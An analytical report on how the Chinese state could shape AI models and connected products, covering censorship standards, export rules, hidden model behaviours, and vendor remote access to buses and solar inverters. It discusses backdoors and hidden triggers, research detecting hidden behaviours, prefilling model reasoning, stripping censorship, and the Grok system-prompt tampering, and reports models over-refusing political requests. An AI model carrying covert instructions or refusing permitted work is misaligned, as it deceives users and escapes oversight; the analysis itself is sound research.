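The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. Officials worried that travellers might reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. These conversations give officials regular contact with people who can change a model. The travel limits also make it harder for an engineer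 to leave and talk about what happened inside the company.

### The October 2026 export proposal

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry published Announcement 48, a draft proposing 40 additions to its list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a newsletter's analysis of the draft, counts 14 bans and 26 licence requirements. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict those for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson said that such tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government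 operations.

Beijing has also used the list for political purposes. It added algorithms in 2020, after Washington threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold to a US company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The addition gave the Chinese government a say in any sale.

The new bans and licences were only proposals, but companies immediately had to register any export of the 40 technologies before making it, and to register exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. Registration applies when a company sells the technology, licenses it or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. It is unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk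 thinks may refer to open-source releases. Companies therefore have to judge for themselves what to report, and a cautious company will remove or hold back anything it is unsure about.

In November Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent had reduced the offensive abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba had also launched its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

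Ding and Anderson describe no order to weaken the models. They point to two signals from the government, the export proposal and a statement in early November by an official at the economic planning agency that China intended to build security measures into AI development. The state had ordered companies to register exports and had proposed banning some exports. The companies appear to have acted before any ban existed, and the claim that they did so because of the proposal is an inference from the sequence of events.

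The inference is reasonable, but the timing leaves room for doubt. Tencent released Hy4 within about six weeks of the announcement. If it weakened the model's offensive abilities by removing hacking material from the training data, it had probably decided to do so earlier or knew the announcement was coming, because that step has to happen before training and is hard to do that quickly for a large model. Tencent may also have used quicker methods after the main training. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the ministry acted.

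The companies also had reasons of their own. The security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, which is publicity that no developer selling abroad wants. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release because of its cyber abilities. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm. The proposal most likely reinforced decisions the companies were already considering.

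The draft is meant to keep technology in China, but it could give Chinese companies more control over products in use abroad. It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but excludes access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source projects. But if developers respond by keeping their weights private, as Alibaba did with its flagship, companies that now run Chinese models themselves would have to use a hosted service to get the newest ones, and the provider can change a hosted model at any time. Alibaba may have wanted the revenue, since hosted access is easier to charge for than a free download.

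The episode is good evidence that Chinese companies may change a product sold abroad without a direct order. It is weaker evidence that they would plant a hidden instruction, because public signals are vague and a useful trigger has to be specific. Someone has to decide what activates the instruction and what the model then does, and someone working for the state has to know both. An official could not convey these details in a speech about safety standards and would have to speak privately to particular engineers. Each person who knew would increase the risk of a leak.

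### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

The US House committees made a more direct allegation about Zhipu in their November report, which has an annex on the company and the Cyberspace Force, the Chinese military's cyber operations branch. The committees found that people connected with a Chinese military hacking unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, according to a summary in *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, an article in World Journal, a Chinese-language American newspaper.

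The US government had already put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, restricting what American companies may sell to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) attributes ten of that day's eleven additions to the entities' role in modernising China's military through advanced AI research. The Edge Malaysia reported that Zhipu was among the ten and that its investors had included Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu "strongly opposes" the decision and says it lacks a factual basis (Cash, 2025, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion*). Its statement, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the company as a product of research at Tsinghua University. Zhipu issued the statement almost two years before the committees' report, so it does not respond to the claim about the visits.

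Visits are evidence of contact, but they do not show what the visitors wanted. The visitors might have been buying a service, testing a model or asking for a special version. Anyone can download Zhipu's open-weight models, so repeated visits suggest that the military wanted more than the public files, such as help adapting a model, though this is a guess. A developer could also help its country's military attack foreign networks without hiding anything in the copies it gives to customers.

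The same caution applies to another claim in World Journal. American officials suspect that the hacking tools used in recent intrusions into federal networks, including one used by the CIA, relied partly on Zhipu's models. The FBI lists a Zhipu model among several that work with one of these tools, Artex. Attackers evidently found the model useful, but they could have downloaded it without the company's knowledge.

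### The case against treating companies as arms of the state

Chinese technology companies want to make money, and their aims often differ from those of officials. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A few months later, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer, both companies were giving feedback on the conditions Washington planned to attach to sales of a better Nvidia chip (Khaleej Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US*, 2026). Beijing may have approved of these contacts, so they do not prove defiance, but they look like the behaviour of customers trying to get the best available hardware.

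Some companies have openly resisted. In 2019 Alibaba and Tencent refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank, according to the Financial Times. Ant began sharing such data with the central bank two years later, after the government forced it to restructure. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York although the internet regulator had suggested that it wait. Within days regulators opened an investigation and removed its app from Chinese app stores, and in 2022 they fined it about $1.2 billion.

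Manus, a Chinese AI startup, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. The two companies had to undo the deal after a Chinese security review, as ChinaTalk recounts. In each of these cases the company pursued its own interests until officials decided the matter was important enough to intervene. Companies can therefore refuse, but one that receives a serious demand from the security services would have good reason to doubt that its refusal would last.

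State agencies also want different things from companies. In 2009 the press regulator rejected the games company NetEase's application to operate *World of Warcraft*, and the Ministry of Culture publicly accused the regulator of exceeding its authority. In AI, the State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees, while the Commerce Ministry now proposes to license exports of the strongest models. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 when no such rule existed. If officials had been directing developers closely, they could have stopped the publication of capable hacking models without drafting a ban afterwards. Rivalry between agencies gives a company some room to play officials against each other, although a demand from the security services is probably the hardest to deflect this way.

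Exposure would also cost a model developer sales, as it would a bus maker that depends on foreign customers. Mint reported that Cursor's developer, Anysphere, was already considering dropping Chinese models, although no one had found a hidden instruction in them. Proof of one would probably drive away many more customers. The risk of losing sales is a strong deterrent in ordinary times, but it is weaker in a war, or if foreign governments exclude Chinese products anyway, because the company then has less trade to lose. It also deters companies more than it deters an employee who acts without telling his managers.

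### What informal influence would leave behind

In December 2020 US prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, who worked in China for the American company Zoom, with conspiring to disrupt video meetings held in the United States to commemorate the Tiananmen killings. According to the complaint, Jin was Zoom's liaison with Chinese police and intelligence agencies. He and others allegedly invented evidence that the hosts had broken Zoom's rules, so that the company would end the meetings. He has not stood trial. If the allegations are true, the Chinese state was able to disrupt meetings in the United States through a Zoom employee, without a backdoor in the software.

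The prosecutors' complaint quotes internal messages, and Zoom had received a subpoena for its records. At a Chinese company, the equivalent messages would be in China, where American prosecutors could not easily get them and employees would risk punishment for leaking them. Some influence leaves public traces. Company registers list the directors whom the state appoints through golden shares, prospectuses name state investors, and researchers can compare successive versions of a model to see whether its abilities have fallen. But a conversation at a Party meeting or a travel debriefing may leave no evidence except the participants' memories.

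A refusal would be just as hard to see. A manager who had talked an official out of an improper request would gain nothing by announcing it and might anger the official. The lack of known refusals to plant backdoors is therefore not evidence that companies would agree to plant them.

The lack of known requests is only weak evidence that none were made, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a product contains a hidden function that officials informally requested, and that such a request would stay out of the public record 95% of the time. Finding no record should lower the buyer's estimate only to about 19%. If specialists then found nothing using a method that would detect the function half the time, the estimate should fall to about 11%.

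## Political rules built into Chinese AI models

Political censorship is the one case in which outsiders can trace a state requirement from a published rule to the behaviour of an AI product. The Chinese government publishes the rule, developers test their models against it, and anyone abroad can download many of these models and ask them about Tiananmen or Xinjiang. The evidence is therefore far better than for any covert instruction. It also gives some idea of where developers can build a government's requirements into a product, and how much work it takes others to remove them.

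### What a developer must do before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the main duties. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before launch. The regulator reported that 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

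A filing works in practice as an approval, though the name suggests a notification. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a company submits its rules for labelling and vetting data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. The regulator's staff reportedly also question the model themselves.

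Pan and Xu write that the Measures require approval of every Chinese model before release. This claim goes further than Article 17, which concerns services to the public. A developer that only posts weights on Hugging Face is not clearly offering such a service. But most leading developers also run a chatbot in China on the same model, so the rules usually affect the weights anyway.

The Measures set no pass marks. TC260, a standards committee under the regulator, introduced the first ones in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Eight of the standard's 31 risk categories fall under core socialist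 values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. Nine more are kinds of discrimination, and the rest cover commercial wrongs, personal rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

For a text chatbot, the standard comes down to these steps:

1. The developer samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection.
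2. It filters all the training data. Assessors then read at least 4,000 random items by hand, of which 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that must be clean.
3. It trains the model further on safety examples. A reviewer has to approve every one of them.
4. It writes at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each political and discrimination risk, and updates them monthly. Assessors check the answers to at least 1,000 of them by hand and at least 1,000 by software. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
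5. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the former and no more than 5% of the latter.
6. Once the service is running, the provider monitors what users type, updates its keywords at least weekly and can suspend people who keep entering prohibited material.

The 90% test matters most for foreign users because it applies to the model's output before any other software processes it. To pass, a developer has to change the model itself rather than add a filter, and everyone who downloads the weights receives that change. A model can pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, which helps explain why providers also add filters.

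The limit on refusals also gives developers a reason to train models to give acceptable answers as well as to refuse. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refused to discuss these subjects would fail.

This GB/T standard is formally only a recommendation, but it was written to support the filing process. CSET, which translated it, considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures on companies that release new models so quickly. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard, alongside CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so developers can hardly claim not to know about these measures. The standard also says that providers should regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find. Chinese regulators evidently treat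 hidden behaviour in models as a hazard at home, but this does not show what a security agency might want in exported models.

### What remains undisclosed

Foreigners can read the rules but not the material that companies use to apply them. Developers do not publish their keyword lists, test questions or assessments, and Colville and colleagues say that outsiders do not know the regulator's exact criteria. The closest public equivalent is a set of sample questions that the standards committee appears to have written. The set lists a question about using social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan under separatism. Its only question about biological weapons is about how to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them.

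Some enforcement is also visible. From April to July 2025 the regulator ran a campaign against misuse of AI. Pan and Xu quote its public report that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 improved its software for blocking political and pornographic content.

Whether these rules amount to a covert external instruction depends on what the product's owner knows. A company that downloads a Qwen model can look up the standard. Its customers may not know that they are using Qwen, because the licences of many Chinese models do not require developers to name the model, so the standard is in effect secret to them even though it is public. The rules do not mention side effects, such as the less secure code that CrowdStrike reported from DeepSeek-R1 when prompts touched on politically sensitive subjects.

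Alibaba trains the political restrictions into its model before publishing it, so they also limit what a chatbot in Brazil that uses the model can discuss. The Measures do not require this. In theory a developer could train a separate version for foreigners, but that would cost more and might attract official attention at home.

### Where the control sits

| Place | What the developer or provider does | What happens when someone downloads the weights |
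|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out or favours certain material before the model learns from it | The effect stays in the weights |
| Later training | Trains the model to refuse some questions and to prefer approved answers to others | The effect stays in the weights until someone retrains or edits them |
| Provider's filter | Runs separate software that checks questions and answers | The filter stays on the provider's server |

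The effect of training data is the hardest to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for it in two base models, which are trained on raw text but not as assistants. The method tunes a reference model to match the tested model's internal activity on harmless text, then looks for subjects on which the two still differ. Qwen2.5 and its reference model differed more on a group of China-sensitive political topics than on any other group. For an early 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the same group ranked in the top 5%.

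The paper presents the Qwen result as strong evidence of a deliberately installed behaviour but makes no claim about intent. This caution is right, because decades of censorship have removed much of the material on protests from the Chinese internet, so these subjects might look unusual inside a model even if its developer had filtered nothing.

The evidence is clearer for later training. Colville and colleagues found almost no official guidance in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and some of the strongest in DeepSeek-R1-0528. DeepSeek built both on the same base model, so most of the difference must come from what the company did afterwards.

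Filters are the easiest controls to identify because they operate outside the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how the official DeepSeek app monitors questions and answers, and interrupts or overwrites those about topics such as Taiwan's status. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with influence campaigns, Moonshot's API blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. Kimi K3 complied with China-critical prompts 64 percentage points less often than with harmless ones. The filter can account for at most about 28 of those points, so most of the restriction would remain if someone ran the model privately.

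Running a Chinese model outside its provider's servers does not always produce freer answers. Colville and colleagues put the same questions to the plain Kimi K2 Thinking model on Hugging Face and to the version on Moonshot's international website. The plain model stayed close to the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. The website version gave balanced answers to some questions, citing Human Rights Watch among others, probably because it could search the web. On other questions, it began to answer from international sources and then replaced the text with a refusal.

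Copies of a model with the same name can answer differently depending on who hosts them. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 with 100 questions in ten China-related categories and found that its answers deviated from those of mostly Western models, while those from a copy on Amazon's cloud service did not. Amazon may have used different settings or a different version, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. A test of one copy is therefore weak evidence about another.

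The Chinese standard also covers models that run on a device. The provider must install a keyword filter on the device and update it regularly over the network, so a phone sold in China could become more restrictive after purchase.

### How strong the restrictions are

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the subjects from posts that Chinese censors had deleted, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

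The accuracy results are less clear-cut. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but the rate for two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, was about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. That may be censorship or the kind of mistake that weak chatbots make about anyone.

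Pan and Xu checked whether Chinese training data alone could explain the gap. If it did, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the American ones when prompted in English. They refused somewhat less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive political topics, so general caution does not explain the gap either. The tested version of ChatGLM, which predates the Measures, refused least of the four Chinese models. This fits the regulatory explanation, although ChatGLM's university origin could also explain it. Pan and Xu say their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals, and three of their four Chinese models date from 2023.

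In 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reported that DeepSeek's echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the models locally, so DeepSeek's server filters could not have caused the difference. CAISI published the results with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to want an independent repeat but not to disbelieve the figures.

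CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Colville and colleagues had a worse impression of the model in English. Both results can be right, because CAISI averaged over many questions, while Colville and colleagues chose subjects where they expected problems.

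Newer Chinese models are not obviously less restricted. In *InfoOps Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless prompts but 18% of prompts critical of China, the largest gap among the 19 models tested. Ten of the models had a gap of less than 10 percentage points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical prompts (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%).

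*Guided Intelligence* covers official guidance that these counts miss. It tested models from ten companies, including foreign companies that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of such guidance. Some answers recited slogans. Others listed China's achievements at length and put the criticism under a single heading, which a count of refusals would record as a normal answer. Answers also varied unexpectedly by language. In English, Qwen3 aggressively defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang, but in Thai and Hindi it cited Amnesty International. The study is qualitative and gives no overall rate, and the researchers asked a question three times if they doubted the first answer.

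To expose hidden reasoning, Colville and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's thoughts for it, including a statement that it had to remember its training on what to say about China and the start of a numbered list. Qwen3 completed the list with rules such as keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. The researchers take this as evidence of the model's instructions, but this method deserves particular caution because a language model will readily continue any list that someone starts for it. Their case would be stronger if the same opening about France or Brazil had produced no such rules.

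### Removing the restrictions

A developer who dislikes these limits can alter the Chinese model, or use its answers to train a different one.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* describes one of several ways people have altered DeepSeek's models, which is to find and remove the parameters most closely associated with censorship. The altered models reportedly answer political questions without refusing and do nearly as well as before on general benchmarks. But Colville and colleagues found that uncensored versions of DeepSeek could still frame their answers in the official way. This is plausible, since a slant consists of many small choices about which facts to include, while refusal is a single recognisable behaviour.

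Researchers also found pro-Beijing answers in products that other companies had built on Chinese models. Abeja, a Japanese company with government funding, built its model on Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked it in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, it presented both the allegations and Beijing's denials, and in one answer it said it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on a DeepSeek model. It gave a balanced account when asked about Taiwan's history "as its own country", but when the researchers typed "it's" by mistake, it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China. Chatbot answers vary between attempts, so the apostrophe may have mattered less than the researchers suggest.

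In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, reported the opposite result. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation. The DeepSeek model's answers included a claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The new model's answer was that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it, and used models from four American companies to judge the answers. It found that the censorship had not carried over to the new model.

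CTGT sells distilled models, though it says that none of them uses a Chinese model. It tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. The most likely explanation is that a distilled model has its own weights and learns only from the answers it receives. CTGT designed this one for financial calculations, so those answers may have contained little about politics. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up another model's traits from unrelated data, but not when the two started from different base models.

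The two findings concern different procedures, since Abeja and NurAI's developer kept the Chinese weights and added to them, and CTGT did not. Abeja wanted a model that was good at Japanese, so its product is better evidence that political framing survives ordinary customisation than that a deliberate attempt to remove it would fail. A company that adapts Kimi for coding would, like Abeja, probably inherit the restrictions. CTGT also knew which subjects to test, whereas someone searching for a secret instruction would not.

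### American models and the question of intent

American models also tend to favour Beijing more when asked in Chinese. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune article, describes a peer-reviewed study in *Nature* in which researchers asked several of these models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If the language made no difference, the figure would be about half.

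The researchers traced the effect to a probable cause, state-coordinated media in training data. They found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and some American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. They then trained Meta's Llama 2, which had seen little or no such material, on 6,400 state-scripted news items. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. This effect can occur without anyone at Meta or OpenAI intending it, and without outside access to either company.

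American companies' own caution can have a similar result. Meta's Oversight Board tested ten commercial models, including DeepSeek's, with requests for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. One refusal from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick included the explanation that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China.

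American models are also an unreliable baseline because they differ among themselves, so a Chinese model's distance from them depends partly on which ones a tester picks. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* places Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at opposite extremes of the American group in how they assess political figures.

A model can acquire a mild pro-Beijing slant from the text it is trained on, so a Beijing-friendly answer, particularly one in Chinese, is poor evidence of a deliberate instruction. But Chinese developers work under a published requirement, their models refuse most often on the subjects it covers, and DeepSeek's models changed markedly after later training. These facts are enough to conclude that companies deliberately caused the refusals and recited slogans, but not the mild slant in some otherwise full answers.

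## Vendor access after sale through updates, data collection and hosted services

A developer that wants political rules in a downloadable model has to train them in before it publishes the weights. A vendor that stays connected to its product can act years after the sale, when it knows who its customers are and whether their country is in a conflict with its own. Most vendors keep the connection for ordinary reasons such as repairing flaws and diagnosing faults, and a hosted AI service cannot work without one. But a vendor can also use the connection to collect more data than the customer expects, install software that does something new, or shut the product down.

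### From the update server to the device

Most connected products receive updates in roughly the same way, whether the product is a bus or a solar inverter, the box that converts a panel's current into the kind the grid uses:

1. The vendor's engineers write new code, and a build system turns it into the file that the device will run.
2. The vendor signs the file with a secret digital key.
3. Someone uploads the file to the update server and chooses which devices should get it, often by model, country or serial number.
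4. The device contacts the server over a mobile network or the owner's Wi-Fi, reports its current version and downloads the file.
5. The device checks the signature and installs the file if it is valid. In a vehicle, the communications unit may pass the file along internal wiring to another component, such as the battery controller.
6. The device restarts and reports the result to the server.

The signature on an update protects customers from a stranger who breaks into the server, because the stranger cannot sign a file, but not from the vendor or anyone who changes the code before the vendor signs it. Russian intelligence hackers changed code before signing at SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, in an operation investigators uncovered in 2020. About 18,000 customers downloaded the altered update, which carried a valid signature. The hackers then broke further into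 only a small fraction of those networks.

The vendor also chooses who receives each update, so it can send one city's buses a different file from the one inspectors elsewhere have examined. An operator who has to approve each update usually sees a version number and a short description, which would look the same for both files.

Some devices also accept commands that don't change their software. A vendor may be able to change a setting, such as how much power an inverter feeds into the grid, or make the device check a server for permission to keep running. The delay Ruter is adding to signals sent to its buses therefore has to cover short commands as well as updates.

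### What happens to a prompt

When someone types a question about a contract into a chatbot app, the app sends it to the provider's server, along with the user's account details and some information about the phone. The server adds the earlier conversation and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the provider writes and the user normally does not see. The system prompt may tell the model what to call itself, today's date and which subjects to avoid. A separate filter may check the question, and the server then picks a model to answer it, which may not be the one it used the day before. The model processes all the text together and writes a reply. Another filter may check the reply before the user sees it, and the provider can keep a record of the exchange.

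The provider of a hosted AI service can change how it behaves within minutes, for every user or for only one. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's American company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other things. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, and it then published its system prompts. Grok had followed a covert external instruction for some hours, and users noticed because the results were so odd. They probably wouldn't have noticed an instruction to recommend one supplier slightly more often than its rivals.

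An update to a customer's device leaves a file there that a specialist can copy and examine later. With a hosted service, the customer can look for changes only in the model's answers, which vary from one attempt to the next even when the service has not changed. A company that uses the model through a programming interface can write its own system prompt, but it cannot directly check whether the provider adds other text.

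### Buses

Yutong acknowledges its connection to its buses and disputes only how far it reaches. According to Sustainable Bus, the company says that the T-Box, the unit that communicates with the outside, has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. That could be literally true even though Ruter found a route to the battery and power supply controls, because Yutong's statement doesn't cover those controls.

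Nobody has shown that Yutong misused the access. The Danish transit agency Movia said the authorities had not told it of any case in which someone deactivated a bus (Fortune, *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback*, 2025). Some accounts went far beyond the findings of Ruter, which had tested one Yutong bus and said that nobody could drive it remotely. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) quotes a German outlet's claim that 850 buses in Norway "could be remotely controlled and even completely stopped from China". Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* reproduces a social media post that said Yutong could "remotely detonate" its buses.

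In January 2026 British officials concluded after a review that a Yutong bus could technically be disabled remotely, but they found no evidence of sabotage, according to RSIS. In May the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the protocols for England's 600 or so Yutong buses require mechanics to install updates in a workshop, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025) reports that Pelican, Yutong's British dealer, says it controls the updates itself and that they require a visit to the vehicle.

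These statements are compatible with the January finding, because a protocol governs how people use a connection but does not remove it. Workshop visits would make it much harder to stop many buses at once through a sudden update, but Pelican's mechanics presumably install software that Yutong wrote, and a delayed instruction in that software would still reach the buses.

Singapore's public statements also relied at first on assurances from electric bus manufacturers. In *Independent Testing to Verify Cybersecurity Capabilities of Electric Public Bus Manufacturer* (2026), a reply to a parliamentary question, the Ministry of Transport said that the manufacturers had given these assurances after technical reviews and that the transport authority was doing more checks.

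Ruter's comparison is weak evidence on whether Chinese buses differ from others, because it tested a new Chinese bus against a three-year-old Dutch one. Age could explain why only the Chinese bus accepted remote updates. Sustainable Bus notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro also accepts them, and the Norwegian advisers whom Movia cited said that the problem applies to every vehicle with this kind of electronics. RSIS proposes testing buses of different makes, models and countries side by side, which would show whether Yutong's access is unusually deep.

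### Solar inverters

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. Over the previous nine months, they had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Inverters normally have a documented connection for updates and maintenance, and utilities typically use firewalls to keep them from communicating directly with China. A hidden cellular radio would let someone bypass the firewall.

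The evidence came from two anonymous people, only one of whom was the source for the batteries. They would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not learn how many the experts had examined, so outsiders cannot tell whether the radios are common or rare. The Energy Department did not confirm the finding. It said that manufacturers often document their products' functions poorly and that such a function "may not have malicious intent". The trade publication pv magazine India (2025) could not verify the report. In the blog post *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the American security specialist Schneier (2025) called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and named sources.

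Three months later the US Federal Highway Administration warned road agencies about undocumented cellular radios in "certain foreign-manufactured power inverters" and battery systems, without naming a country. TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025) reprinted the Reuters story about the warning. The transportation department described the warning as a summary of "public and unclassified reporting", which could include the earlier Reuters article, so it may not be independent confirmation. However, the warning also cited federal and state reports and national assessments, which may have given it an independent basis. pv magazine noted that it did not identify the suspect equipment, which left road agencies to scan everything.

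Manufacturers often use one circuit board in several products, so an undocumented radio could be a leftover part that the model doesn't need. To distinguish this from a deliberate backdoor, an investigator would need to know whether the radio had power and a working SIM card, and whether the inverter's software acted on commands received through it. No public account includes any of this information. In May 2025, the month of the first Reuters report, the Danish industry group Green Power Denmark also reported unexplained components in imported energy equipment, again without public evidence of misuse.

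Governments take the weak evidence seriously because Chinese inverters are so widely used. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents companies that compete with Chinese ones, estimates that inverters made in China connect over 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity. Experts told Reuters that someone who controlled three or four gigawatts could cause widespread disruption. An expert in DW put the figure at about ten, which is still only about 5% of the estimated total. DW also reports no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

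A vendor has disabled inverters after sale, though apparently for business reasons. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*. Units without an internet connection kept working. The affected inverters had not been sold through Sol-Ark, an American company that sells Deye-built inverters under its own name. EG4 Electronics (2024), a rival American supplier, said messages on the devices referred to exclusivity agreements. Sol-Ark denied having any control over Deye's actions and offered the owners equivalent inverters at a discount.

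Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and automatically show a warning if the check fails, without anyone at the company acting. It also said that it does not sell in the United States. This explains the warning better than it explains the shutdowns. Even if the process was automatic, someone had decided on the rule it followed. The inverters may have received the result of the check from a server, which would explain why those offline were unaffected. If so, whoever ran the server could also decide which units failed the check.

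Deye openly tells customers that its support team can update an inverter's software remotely. But homeowners who had bought through unofficial channels do not seem to have known that a rule could also stop the inverter from running. The rule benefited Deye and apparently its sales partners, and harmed the owners. If Deye had not disclosed it, the rule was a covert external instruction. There is no sign that any government asked for it, but the case shows that a Chinese vendor's rule could disable equipment in other countries. An official would need little more than a different list of serial numbers to do the same.

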